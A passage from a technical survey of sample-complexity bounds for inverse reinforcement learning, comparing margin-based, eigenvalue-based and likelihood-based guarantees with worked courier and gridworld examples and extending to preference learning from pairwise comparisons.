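An example from Metelli and colleagues shows what happens when the error is too large. The expert's action leads to the first of two states with probability ½ + η/4, but the learner estimates this probability as ½ − η/4. For rewards between −1 and 1 that depend only on the state, the set that fits the true probability and the set that fits the estimate are at least 1 apart, however small η is. If the alternative action leads to each state with probability ½, the margin is η/4 and the error is η/2, twice the margin. When the margin is zero, the origin is on the boundary of the hull, and no finite number of samples gives a guarantee.

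A learner rarely knows b in advance, but it can sometimes check its answer afterwards. The third step also shows that F·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁, where ‖R̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in R̂. The learner can compute this sum directly, and it can use the number of samples to compute a value of ε that holds with probability 1 − δ. If ε‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1, the reward is good.

### From transitions to a number of samples

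An error of at most τ in each transition probability becomes an error of at most

2τ · ((S−1)γ+1)/(1−γ)²

in each entry of F. The proof expands (I − γP₁)⁻¹ into a sum over future steps and adds up the errors made at each step. Setting this expression equal to b/2 determines τ. A standard concentration inequality then gives the number of samples needed to reach that accuracy:

N ≥ (64/(αb²)) · (((S−1)γ+1)/(1−γ)²)² · log(4SA/δ).

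Here a sample is a step from the starting state to a random state, followed by one observed transition from there. The reachability constant α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state in that first step. These S probabilities sum to 1, so α can't exceed 1/S. Komanduru and Honorio summarise their bound as order S² log(SA)/b², which treats α as fixed. With α at its largest possible value, the bound grows as S³.

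The published version replaces S in the middle factor with the largest number of states that any action can lead to from one state. This number can be much smaller than S when each action has few possible outcomes, but the proof requires that the expert's action be able to lead from the starting state to every state, which makes the number equal to S. The change therefore reduces the factor only if the learner can start in any state it likes.

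For S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, b = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the three factors are 64,000, 828,100 and 8.07, and their product is about 4×10¹¹. A simulator producing a million transitions per second would need five days to generate that many, and no physical experiment could collect nearly as many.

This upper bound can far exceed what a particular problem needs. In one problem with exactly these constants, the expert's action leads to each of the ten states with equal probability, and the other three actions lead with equal probability to each of the nine states other than state 1. All 30 F vectors are then equal, with 0.1 in the first place and −1/90 in the others, and a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere is correct. With 50 transitions from each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 2000 in total, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the expert's action has led to state 1 at least once from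 every state. That would usually be enough for a learner looking for a state that only the expert's action reaches.

Most of the 4×10¹¹ comes from the long horizon. The factor 828,100 allows for errors that are all in the worst direction and accumulate over a long future. With γ = 0.1, the factor falls to 5.5 and N falls to about 2.8 million.

### The experiments

Komanduru and Honorio used γ = 0.1 in their experiments. They generated thirty random problems with five states and five actions, and thirty more with seven of each, all with a margin of about 0.0032. A trial succeeded if the recovered reward satisfied every inequality under the true transition probabilities. Their program's success rate reached almost 100 per cent shortly after N passed S² log(SA)/b², while Ng and Russell's program had a much lower rate. For five states this threshold is about 8 million. The full formula, with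 δ = 0.05 and α at its maximum of 0.2, would require about 700 million, so its constants are much larger than these problems needed, even at a short horizon.

In the published version they also compared their program with Bayesian IRL, Gaussian-process IRL and Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights approach, all of which did much worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the multiplicative-weights approach, which aims to match the expert's value. With seven states and seven actions there are 42 inequalities, and violating one of them may barely reduce the value. Still, a method designed to match value is evidently unsuitable for finding a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal.

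### How much data any method needs

Two years later, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) examined how few samples could be enough. It uses a family of problems that are hard to tell apart but have no correct reward in common. Each problem has two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with probability 1/S, and the other action's probabilities differ from these by a vector of length r, whose direction is different in each problem.

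They choose the directions by spreading points over a sphere and joining neighbours to form a polytope. Each face of the polytope gives one problem, and the cone from the origin through that face contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in that problem. Different cones meet only at their boundaries, so the representative reward of one problem fails in all the others, and finding the right reward amounts to identifying the problem. In the simplest version, the polytope is a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and there are S problems.

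Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can identify one of K equally likely possibilities from data. The probability of error is at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log K,

where I is the information that the data contain about which possibility is true. Here each transition contributes at most 2r²S/(1−Sr), so if the tilt is small the learner needs a long trajectory. With K = S and r at the value they choose, every method fails at least half the time if the trajectory has no more than

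(S−1) · (½ log S − log 2) · (1 − √(S/(2(S−1)))) + 1

states. This grows as S log S. For 100 states it comes to about 47.

The lower bound of S log S is further from the upper bound than the latter's factor of S² log(SA) suggests, because the margin b shrinks roughly as S^(−1.5) in this family of problems. As a result, 1/b² grows as S³ and the upper bound grows at least as S⁵ log S. A second version of the result leaves b free and gives a lower bound of order log S/(S²b²). Both bounds then contain 1/b², so the dependence on the margin is inherent in the problem class. The dependence on the number of states remains unsettled, with a gap of at least S⁴ between the bounds.

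In the simulations, with seven states, seven actions and b ≈ 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples and S² log(SA)/b² is about 19 million. All five methods succeeded less than half the time below or near the lower bound, and improved only well above it. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence that the bound is tight, since the results would also agree with a much lower bound. Metelli and colleagues also point out that the proof concerns picking a reward from a finite set. Their own minimax rates are for estimating every reward that fits the expert's behavior.

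### A margin is not an eigenvalue

The bound has b² in its denominator, but b is different from the smallest eigenvalue of FᵀF, where F is the matrix whose rows are the F vectors. Every row sums to zero, so FᵀF sends the vector of ones to zero, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0 in every IRL problem of this kind. If the bound divided by that eigenvalue, it would always be infinite. In the ten-state example above, nine of the ten eigenvalues are zero, yet the margin b is 0.1.

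A few vectors in the plane show how much the two quantities can differ. The margin is again the largest worst-case inner product that a weight vector can achieve with these vectors, where the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.

| Vectors | Smallest eigenvalue of FᵀF | Condition number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) | 0.00000025 | 16 million | 1 |
| (1, 0.001) and (−1, 0.001) | 0.000002 | 1 million | 0.001 |
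| Three unit vectors at 120° | 1.5 | 1 | none |

The vectors (1,1) and (1,1.001) are almost parallel, so a regression could not reliably determine both weights from them, but the weights (1,0) give a product of 1 with each. The vectors (1,c) and (−1,c) are nearly opposite when c is small. The first weight adds to one product what it subtracts from the other, so only the second weight can raise both, and the margin is c. The three vectors at 120° are perfectly conditioned and sum to zero. Their products with any weights also sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and only the zero reward makes the expert optimal.

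The smallest eigenvalue of FᵀF depends on the worst-determined direction of the weights, but a margin requires only one direction that works. If n vectors have margin b, the largest eigenvalue is at least nb², though the smallest can still be zero.

The margin and the smallest singular value are still analogous, and Ramdas and Peña make the analogy precise. The smallest singular value of an invertible matrix (the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of FᵀF) is the distance to the nearest matrix that is not invertible. For vectors of unit length, the absolute value of the Euclidean margin is the smallest change to the vectors that puts the problem on the boundary between having a solution and having none. Both therefore measure the distance to an ill-posed problem, for equations in the first case and inequalities in the second. Komanduru and Honorio's b is also a distance, from the origin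 to the hull of the F vectors, where a point's distance from the origin is its largest coordinate in absolute value.

### When nearly dependent features matter

With general features instead of one per state, the reward is R = Φθ, where Φ has a row for each state and a column for each feature. The inequalities become (FΦ)θ ≥ 0, and the margin is the largest value that the smallest entry of (FΦ)θ can take when the absolute values of the entries of θ sum to 1.

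Adding a feature can never reduce this margin, because the learner can give it zero weight. If one feature alone explains the expert with margin 0.1, adding an almost identical second feature leaves the margin at 0.1 or more. The theorem does not require separating the two features' weights, which would be nearly impossible.

The margin shrinks if the expert's behaviour depends on the small difference between two features. For example, a courier who bills customers by the kilometre wants to maximise kilometres billed minus kilometres driven, and the two features are kilometres driven and kilometres billed. In one choice, the courier's preferred route is longer by 1 km driven and 1 + η km billed. In another, it is shorter by 1 km driven and 1 − η km billed. The feature differences are (1, 1+η) and (−1, −1+η), and the best weights are (−½, ½), with a margin of η/2. Cutting η from 1 to 0.01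 reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.005 and multiplies 1/b² by 10,000. No other weights give a larger margin, because rewarding longer routes favours the courier's route in the first choice but the alternative in the second.

For the courier who chooses between time and fuel and always takes route A, the margin is 1 at every ρ below 1, even though λ_min(M) = 1−ρ goes to zero. This is because the weights (1,0) give a product of 1 with both feature differences, (1,1) and (1,−1), and each kind of choice counts once towards the margin, however rare it is. Rarity affects the bound through α instead. Komanduru and Honorio's formula doesn't apply directly to a single decision with known features, but the counterpart of α is the probability of a conflict, (1−ρ)/2, and a bound that divides by it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

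Here too, the learned reward meets one of the three goals and fails the other two. For this courier, the program returns weights of (1, 0), while the true weights are (0.8, 0.2). The learned reward reproduces the courier's choices in both situations, and would do so in a district with any ρ. But it is wrong as an estimate of the weights because it gives fuel no weight, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. It also fails on some unfamiliar choices. For example, the courier would turn down a route that saves one unit of time but uses five more units of fuel than the alternative, yet that route scores higher under the learned reward.

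Independent features are no protection against a small margin either. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, let the state be any number between −1 and 1 and write the reward as a weighted sum of orthonormal functions, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines. Such features have a condition number of 1 when states are spread evenly. The margin, which they define on the weights, can nevertheless be as small as one likes. If the learner keeps k functions, the number of transitions it needs is of order

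k² log(k/δ) / (b − cℓ)²,

where c is the spacing of the grid on which the program checks the inequalities, and ℓ limits how fast the products can change between grid points. A smaller margin therefore also requires a finer grid. For sufficiently smooth dynamics and a basis of sines and cosines, k itself has to grow as 1/√b, and the total becomes of order b⁻³ log(1/(bδ)).

Dexter and colleagues measured the margin b of randomly generated problems by solving the program with almost exact transition probabilities. The smallest reward that satisfies F·R ≥ 1 has absolute values summing to exactly 1/b, so they took the reciprocal of that sum. When they ran the algorithm on sampled transitions, the number of samples it needed depended substantially on the margin, even though every problem used the same perfectly independent features.

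## Solving equations for the weights: bounds that divide by the smallest eigenvalue

Komanduru and Honorio's program needs only one reward that satisfies every inequality, so it can leave a feature out. A method that recovers the weights has to determine θ in every direction, including the one that shifts weight between two nearly identical features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) recovers the weights by solving linear equations obtained from watching an agent that is still learning. Its example is a driver practising on a new circuit, whose mistakes help show which situations are bad. An expert who never gets into those situations provides much less evidence about them.

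### Equations from learning steps

The learner's policy depends on p adjustable numbers, the policy parameters z. A policy-gradient learner repeatedly moves z in the direction in which the value of its policy rises fastest. Let J be the Jacobian of the feature expectation, a matrix with p rows and d columns. Its entry in row k and column i is the rate at which the i-th feature expectation changes as the learner changes the k-th parameter. Since the value is θ·μ(z), its gradient is Jθ, and a learning step of size hₜ is

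zₜ₊₁ − zₜ = hₜ Jₜ θ.

Suppose the observer knows the policy parameters, the step sizes and the Jacobians. Each learning step then supplies p linear equations in the d unknown weights. After m steps, the observer chooses the weights that minimise the sum of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ − hₜJₜθ‖² over all steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives the least-squares formula

θ̂ = (Σₜ hₜ² JₜᵀJₜ)⁻¹ Σₜ hₜ Jₜᵀ(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ).

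With exact Jacobians, θ̂ equals θ, scale included, provided the inverse exists. It exists unless some non-trivial combination of the features has a zero gradient at every step. (Ramponi and colleagues ask for the weighted sum of the Jacobians to have full rank. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because Jacobians from different steps can cancel in a sum.)

If two features are nearly equal wherever the learner goes, so are their columns in J. A feature that the learner cannot influence has a column of zeros, so its weight stays unknown even if the feature is independent of all the others.

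In practice the observer sees only trajectories, so the full algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates the policy parameters by behavioural cloning. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights. Doubling the weights and halving the step sizes fits the same learning equally well, so LOGEL cannot recover the scale of the reward.

### Two bounds with different powers

Ramponi and colleagues prove two bounds, one for when the policy parameters are known and one for when they are estimated by behavioral cloning. Both assume that the observer estimates the Jacobians from N trajectories per policy and that the step sizes are 1.

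For known parameters, let Ψ be the matrix that stacks the Jacobians of all m steps, Ψ̂ its estimate, and B_J a limit on the size of the Jacobians. If the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ̂ᵀΨ̂ is at least λ, then with high probability

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C · (B_J/λ) · √(pd log(2/δ)/(2N)) · (√(log(pd)/m) + √(pd)),

where C is a constant. The proof scales Ψ so that λ describes an average over learning steps, not a sum.

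The bound for cloned parameters covers a single learning step by a learner whose action is a weighted sum of state features plus Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C · (B_J + B_S²B_R)/σ_min(J) · √(log(2/δ)/(Nη)).

Here σ_min(J) is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, and B_S and B_R limit the sizes of the state features and the reward features. The policy uses the state features to choose actions, and η is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of their averaged second-moment matrix. Near-dependence among either the reward features or the state features can therefore loosen the bound.

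An eigenvalue of JᵀJ is the square of a singular value of J, so halving σ_min(J) doubles the bound for cloned parameters but quadruples the bound for known ones. To keep the error fixed, N has to rise by a factor of 4 for cloned parameters and 16 for known ones. The proofs show, however, that knowing more about the learner doesn't make near-dependence worse.

### Where the factors come from

Write Ψ̂ = Ψ + E, where E is the error in the estimated Jacobians. If the observer knows the parameters exactly, the formula for θ̂ gives

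θ̂ − θ = −(Ψ̂ᵀΨ̂)⁻¹ (ΨᵀEθ + EᵀEθ).

The inverse stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/λ, which gives the bound its 1/λ factor. The proof then bounds the size of the bracket separately, which makes the result looser than necessary. The inverse stretches vectors most in the worst-determined direction, but Ψ̂ᵀ shrinks them most in that same direction. The product (Ψ̂ᵀΨ̂)⁻¹Ψ̂ᵀ therefore stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/√λ, which equals 1/σ_min(Ψ̂).

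The proof for cloned parameters uses Wedin's 1973 perturbation theorem. Cloning errors distort the observed step, which is the difference between two estimated parameter vectors, and also make the observer evaluate the Jacobian at a slightly wrong policy. Both errors shrink as 1/√(Nη), and solving the equations multiplies them by 1/σ_min(J).

Wedin's theorem also requires the error in the estimated Jacobian to be smaller than σ_min(J), since otherwise the estimate could be singular. The final statement omits this condition, which imposes a minimum number of samples that grows as 1/σ_min(J)². The constant C contains another large factor, T/(1−γ), which is 500 in the gridworld experiments, where the discount is 0.96 and the trajectories have length 20.

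### Two columns at a small angle

Let J have the columns (1, 0) and (cos ω, sin ω), so that ω is the angle between the two features' gradients. Then JᵀJ is the courier's matrix M with ρ = cos ω, and its smallest eigenvalue is about ω²/2 for small ω. The last column of the table applies the appendix's limit on the Jacobian error with B_J = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Angle | ρ = cos ω | 1/σ_min(J) | 1/λ_min(JᵀJ) | Trajectories needed before the bound applies |
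|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 25.8° | 0.9 | 3.2 | 10 | 74 |
| 8.1° | 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 738 |
| 2.6° | 0.999 | 32 | 1000 | 7378 |

At an angle of 8.1°, true weights of (0.8, 0.2) produce the step (0.998, 0.028). If the observer measures the second coordinate as 0.038, the formula returns weights of about (0.73, 0.27). The error grows from 0.01 in the step to 0.1 in the weights, a factor of 1/σ_min(J). An error of 0.085 in a step of length 1 is enough to swap the two weights.

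### A bias that more learning steps do not remove

Errors in the Jacobians behave differently from errors in the measured step. If they are independent across steps and average to zero, the term ΨᵀEθ also averages out as m grows. The term EᵀEθ contains squares, which cannot cancel. Suppose EᵀE averages to τ² times the identity matrix. With ever more learning steps, the estimate then settles at

(G + τ²I)⁻¹ G θ,

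where G is the average of JᵀJ. In a direction where G has eigenvalue λ, the estimate keeps only the fraction λ/(λ + τ²) of the true weight, just as if the observer had added an L2 penalty of size τ². For the two columns at 8.1° and τ² = 0.01, the sum of the weights shrinks by half a per cent, but their difference shrinks by half. The observer would infer (0.65, 0.35) from unlimited learning steps.

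Only more trajectories per policy reduce τ², which falls as 1/N. The proof gives this rate for the bias, but the theorem uses a slower common factor of 1/√N. Ramponi and colleagues take the point about bias from McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014), who note in *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* that unbiased estimation is possible if the noise covariance is known. The observer could then subtract τ²I from the estimated matrix, but when λ is much smaller than τ², that leaves a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

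The same noise can make the conditioning look better than it is. It adds about τ² to every eigenvalue of Ψ̂ᵀΨ̂, the estimated matrix to which the theorem's condition applies. The condition can therefore hold with λ near τ² even if the true Jacobians are singular. The proof's error bound is then at least as large as the weights themselves, so the guarantee is uninformative.

### The experiments

The main test used a gridworld with five regions, whose rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The recovered weights approached the true ones as batches grew from 5 to 50 trajectories with one learning step, and also as the number of learning steps rose from 2 to 10 with batches of only 5 trajectories. Over 20 runs, Ramponi and colleagues saw no sign that the bias mattered.

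This is weak evidence about conditioning. The five region features always sum to 1, like the lane features in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, so the columns of the true Jacobian sum to zero. The matrix in the least-squares formula is therefore exactly singular, and its estimate is invertible only because of sampling noise. The failure is hard to see because the true weights have only a small component in the undetermined direction, in which all five weights increase equally. An estimate that missed this component completely would be off by only a tenth of the length of the weight vector.

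LOGEL also recovered the weights of learners that did not follow the policy gradient, including one using Q-learning. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that every policy improves on the one before it, failed on the policy-gradient learner.

In two simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo suite, LOGEL inferred rewards from learning steps 10 to 20. On Hopper, with two features, it found a reward that trained a new agent well. On Reacher, with a grid of 26 overlapping distance features plus a penalty on large actions, the recovered reward worked but made learning slower. Both tests measured the new agent's return in the same environment, averaged over 10 runs. This is closer to testing imitation than to testing recovery of the weights, and near-dependence among the features does not necessarily lower the return. None of the experiments varied the similarity of the features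 or reported λ.

A preliminary driving experiment shows how much the measure of error matters. The true normalised weights were 0.9980 for a crash and 0.0017 for each decision step, and LOGEL returned 0.9424 and 0.0401. These are close as vectors, and Ramponi and colleagues call them "quite similar". But a crash is as bad as about 590 steps of delay under the true weights and about 24 under the recovered ones. A car that used the recovered reward at a different junction might take far more risk to save time.

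A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), replaces the weighted features with a neural network because a sufficiently expressive set of features is hard to choose. It clones one policy from a bundle of consecutive trajectories. A larger bundle reduces sampling error but mixes policies that differ more, and the paper's error bound adds the two effects. The bound does not divide by the smallest eigenvalue because it limits only the error of the cloned policy and does not measure how well the data determine the reward.

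### Inverse linear-quadratic control

Control engineers solve similar equations for a different kind of agent. In linear-quadratic control, the state is a vector s that changes at the rate As + Ba, where a is the control input and the matrices A and B describe the dynamics. The controller minimises

s(T)ᵀH s(T) + ∫ (sᵀQs + aᵀRa) dt.

This is a linear reward with the sign reversed. The features are products of pairs of state or input variables, and the weights are the entries of Q, R and H. The optimal controller applies a = −K(t)s, where the gain K(t) sets how strongly it reacts to each state variable at time t.

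Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, recover both the dynamics and the cost from N noisy trajectories. If sᵀP(t)s is the lowest cost still to come, optimality requires

BᵀP(t) = R K(t)

at every moment. Once the observer knows A, B and K, the matrix P depends linearly on the cost weights, so this is a set of linear equations for them. Yu and Ni fix the overall scale through the trace of R. They also assume that H is a known multiple of Q, because potential shaping would otherwise leave Q and H undetermined whenever there are fewer inputs than state variables.

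Three conditioning indices describe how well the data determine each stage:

- c_X is the smallest eigenvalue, over the whole horizon, of X(t)X(t)ᵀ, where the columns of X(t) are the states of the N trajectories at time t. It is small if the trajectories leave some direction of the state almost unexplored, and it governs the recovery of K.
- c_AB is the smallest eigenvalue of ∫ΔK(t)ΔK(t)ᵀdt, where ΔK is the gain's deviation from its average over time. The trajectories reveal only the combination A − BK(t), so a constant gain would make it impossible to separate A from B. A finite horizon helps because the gain usually changes as the end approaches.
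- c_QRH is the smallest residual BᵀP − RK, measured over the whole horizon, that a unit change in the cost weights can cause. It is small if some change in the weights hardly affects which controller is optimal.

With noiseless trajectories, the dynamics and the cost are unique if all three indices are positive. If Q is positive definite, a positive c_QRH is also necessary.

With noise, errors in one stage carry over to the next. The bound on the gain error contains 1/c_X² and the bound on the error in B contains 1/c_AB², where c_X and c_AB are eigenvalues. The bound on the weight error contains 1/(c_QRH − e), where e is the error in the estimated equations, and it applies only if e is below c_QRH. Since c_QRH is a singular value, this bound corresponds to the 1/σ_min(J) bound, including its burn-in. Yu and Ni also prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the smoothed measurement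 errors and the time step shrink.

Their bound improves when the observer samples each trajectory more densely, but it isn't a sample-complexity result in the number of demonstrations, N. If additional trajectories start from a similar mix of states, c_X grows in proportion to N, but so do the terms it divides. More demonstrations did help in simulations. For two masses connected by springs, raising N from 30 to 1000 cut the relative error in the weights from 6.4 to 1.6 per cent at moderate noise.

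Unlike Ramponi and colleagues, Yu and Ni deliberately worsened the conditioning, using a fixed system with four state variables and two inputs. Each row below averages 30 trials. An estimate of zero would score 2 for the dynamics and 1 for the weights. The mismatch compares the squared deviation of the recovered controller's trajectories with the size of the expert's trajectories.

| Data | Dynamics error | Weight error | Trajectory mismatch |
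|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2-second horizon | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2-second horizon, smaller starting states | 1.936 | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 2-second horizon, first ten samples for the cost stage | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.525 |

The last row is the most informative, since c_X and c_AB stayed close to their values in the first row. The dynamics error hardly changed, while the weight error rose fourteenfold. However, the size of c_QRH did not predict the size of the weight error, which was almost the same in the last row, where c_QRH was 0.056, as in the middle row, where it was 0.006. The horizon, the number of trajectories and the starting states also all differed in the middle row. These runs used a regularised version of the algorithm that the theorems don't cover.

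The same type of condition appears when the controls have upper and lower limits. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, Yu and Wang (2026) differentiate the optimal trajectory with respect to the weights and collect the inner products of these derivatives in a matrix. If this matrix is positive definite, no other nearby weights produce the same trajectory. A control at its limit typically doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it contributes nothing to the matrix.

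Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, need no such condition for their main guarantee. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, their method finds a cost for which the observed behaviour is optimal. They leave identifiability to future work.

### The estimator or the problem?

We can use the courier example to test whether the 1/λ factor reflects a real shortage of information. Suppose the courier is still learning, and the log-odds of taking route A are z·x. The courier starts at z = 0, choosing at random, so the Jacobian J is M/4 and the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is (1−ρ)²/16. Conflicts are rare, so the courier also learns about them slowly. With weights (0.8, 0.2) and ρ = 0.99, one step of size 1 raises the probability of route A from 0.5 to 0.622 when the features agree, but only to 0.5004 when they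 conflict.

If the observer can read z directly and estimates the Jacobian from N recorded choices, the bound for known parameters makes N grow as 1/λ², or 1/(1−ρ)⁴, which is a 100-million-fold increase from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.99. The true increase is about 200-fold, because the only error in the estimated Jacobian is in how often conflicts occur. A standard error of 10 per cent in θ₁ − θ₂ takes about 100 choices at ρ = 0 and 20,000 at ρ = 0.99. Perturbation analysis allows for errors of the same size in every direction, but here the errors are small where the Jacobian is small. An observer who knew ρ could compute the Jacobian and would need no recorded choices.

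If the observer sees only the courier's choices, detecting a shift from 0.5 to 0.5004, even with a standard error as large as the shift, takes 1.8 million conflicts, or about 360 million choices. At ρ = 0, about 360 choices are enough. The ratio between the two is one million, or 1/(1−ρ)³. N grows at the same rate in the bound for cloned parameters, where 1/σ_min(J)² contributes two powers of 1/(1−ρ) and 1/η contributes the third. No unbiased estimator can do better with these data, because the choices depend on θ₁ − θ₂ only through that shift.

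But these data are unusually poor. An entropy-regularised courier with the same weights and β = 1 who had finished learning would take route A in 65 per cent of conflicts, and about 2,400 choices would be enough for the same relative precision. The amount of extra data that near-dependence requires thus depends on what the agent's behaviour reveals as well as on the features. Finding out how much of this extra data is unavoidable for entropy-regularised experts requires a lower bound like the one Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove.

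## Likelihood from comparisons and whole trajectories: errors weighted by the feature covariance

Ramponi and colleagues measure an error in the weights by its ordinary length, so for the courier an error along (1,−1) counts as much as an equally long one along (1,1). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead measures an error by how much it changes the reward differences in the data. The paper is mainly about training language models, where people compare a model's responses and the developer fits a reward to their choices. It then applies the same method to IRL by treating a demonstration as the expert's choice of one trajectory over all the others.

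### The model and the bound

A sample here is a comparison, which consists of a state, two actions and a person's answer. Let x be the features of the first action minus those of the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the first action with probability

sigmoid(θ·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)).

An entropy-regularised courier with β = 1 follows exactly this rule, so each of the courier's choices is one comparison. The learner uses maximum likelihood, picking from all weights of length at most B those that give the recorded answers the highest probability. The features have length at most L. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which matters when each action has its own indicator feature. The proof doesn't use this condition, and it isn't needed in the courier example.

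The matrix that measures conditioning is the average

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

over the N recorded comparisons. Zhu and colleagues call it a covariance, although it doesn't subtract the mean. For the courier its expected value is M, with smallest eigenvalue 1−ρ. Write u = θ̂ − θ for the error in the weights. For any κ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(uᵀ(Σ + κI)u) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(g²N) + κB² ), with g = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

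C is a universal constant whose value the paper doesn't give, and g is the smallest slope the sigmoid can have at any reward difference the model allows. (The lemma prints LB where the proof has 2LB. The proof is right, because a difference between two feature vectors can have length 2L.)

Since uᵀΣu is the average of (u·x)² over the data, the bound limits the typical error in the reward differences that people judged. κ only affects how the theorem measures errors. It doesn't bias the estimate here, because the learner doesn't add a penalty to its loss.

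### Why the smallest eigenvalue drops out

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradient.

1. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood. Its Hessian is the average of xxᵀ times the slope of the sigmoid at θ·x. The slope is at least g, so the curvature along u is at least g·uᵀΣu.
2. The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true weights do. This is possible only if the gradient at the true weights is large enough to offset the curvature, which gives (g/2)·uᵀΣu ≤ |gradient·u|.
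3. The gradient is an average of the vectors x, each multiplied by the difference between a person's answer and its probability. These differences average to zero. If the gradient's squared size is measured with (Σ + κI)⁻¹, its mean is at most d/N, and a concentration inequality adds a term of order log(1/δ)/N.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two previous steps. The error can't be longer than 2B, which accounts for the term κB².

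The eigenvalues cancel in the third step. If Σ has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the mean there is at most

(1/N) · ( λ₁/(λ₁+κ) + … + λ_d/(λ_d+κ) ),

and each fraction is below 1, however small its eigenvalue. A feature difference that rarely occurs adds little curvature, but it also adds little noise. The variance of the weight error in a direction with eigenvalue λ is of order 1/(λN), and the weighted norm multiplies it by λ. Twenty copies of one feature contribute a single non-zero fraction, so the proof would support a smaller number than the d in the theorem.

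The bound therefore holds even if λ_min(Σ) is zero. In some cases κ can also be zero. With one indicator feature per action, Σ always has a zero eigenvalue, because adding the same number to every weight changes no comparison. Requiring the weights to sum to zero excludes that direction, and κ = 0 is allowed if a chain of comparisons links every action to every other.

### Converting back to ordinary distance

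The ordinary length of u is at most its weighted length divided by √(λ_min(Σ) + κ). For a fixed ordinary error ε, the number of comparisons therefore grows as 1/(λ_min(Σ)ε²). For the courier, this number is a hundred times larger at ρ = 0.99 than at ρ = 0.

The bound on the ordinary error is also uninformative until N is large enough. The two terms under the root are equal when κ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²g²N). While this κ exceeds λ_min(Σ), the bound is of the same order as B, the largest length the weight vector can have. In the courier example, with B = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, κ falls below λ_min(M) at about 200 choices for ρ = 0 and about 20,000 for ρ = 0.99.

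Sometimes only one reward difference, θ·x, matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in θ·x is at most √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) times the weighted error with κ = 0. With M in place of Σ, this factor takes the following values for the courier.

| Choice | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree, x = (1,1) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Features conflict, x = (1,−1) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 44.7 |
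| Only time differs, x = (1,0) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 22.4 |

In the first two rows, the squared factor is the reciprocal of how often that choice occurs. At ρ = 0.99, conflicts make up one choice in 200, so their squared factor is 200. Averaged over the district where the courier works, the squared factor is always d = 2, so near-dependence doesn't hurt predictions there.

The matrix Σ depends on which comparisons the learner records, not on the answers, so the learner can compute these factors before collecting any answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner that can choose its questions should ask about the pair with the largest factor.

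### Rankings of several options

Zhu and colleagues also cover rankings of K options. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks a top option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Σ now averages xxᵀ over all K(K−1)/2 pairs in each list.

The learner can either maximise the likelihood of full rankings of K options or split each ranking into pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. OpenAI used the second method for its language model InstructGPT. The bound for full rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ in front of (d + log(1/δ)), which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. Full likelihood has the smaller variance as the number of rankings N grows, and it had smaller errors in simulations with three random features and lists of four or nine options. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning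 beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) later proved that longer lists help. If the learner chooses which K options a person ranks in each of N rounds, the loss of its final policy is of order d/√(KN), up to logarithmic factors.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The method extends to sequences of actions in two ways. In the first, a person compares two trajectories that start from the same state. The bound keeps its form, but x is now the difference between the trajectories' total features. Totals over T steps can be T times as large as the features of a single step, so the exponents in g become ±2TLB.

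The second is maximum-entropy IRL, in which the learner sees only the expert's trajectories. Zhu and colleagues describe their result as the first sample-complexity bound for this method. They assume deterministic transitions and an expert who picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If n is the largest number of trajectories that can start from one state, then

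√(uᵀ(Σ + κI)u) ≤ C · √( n²(d + log(1/δ))/(g²N) + κB² ).

Here a sample is a whole trajectory, and

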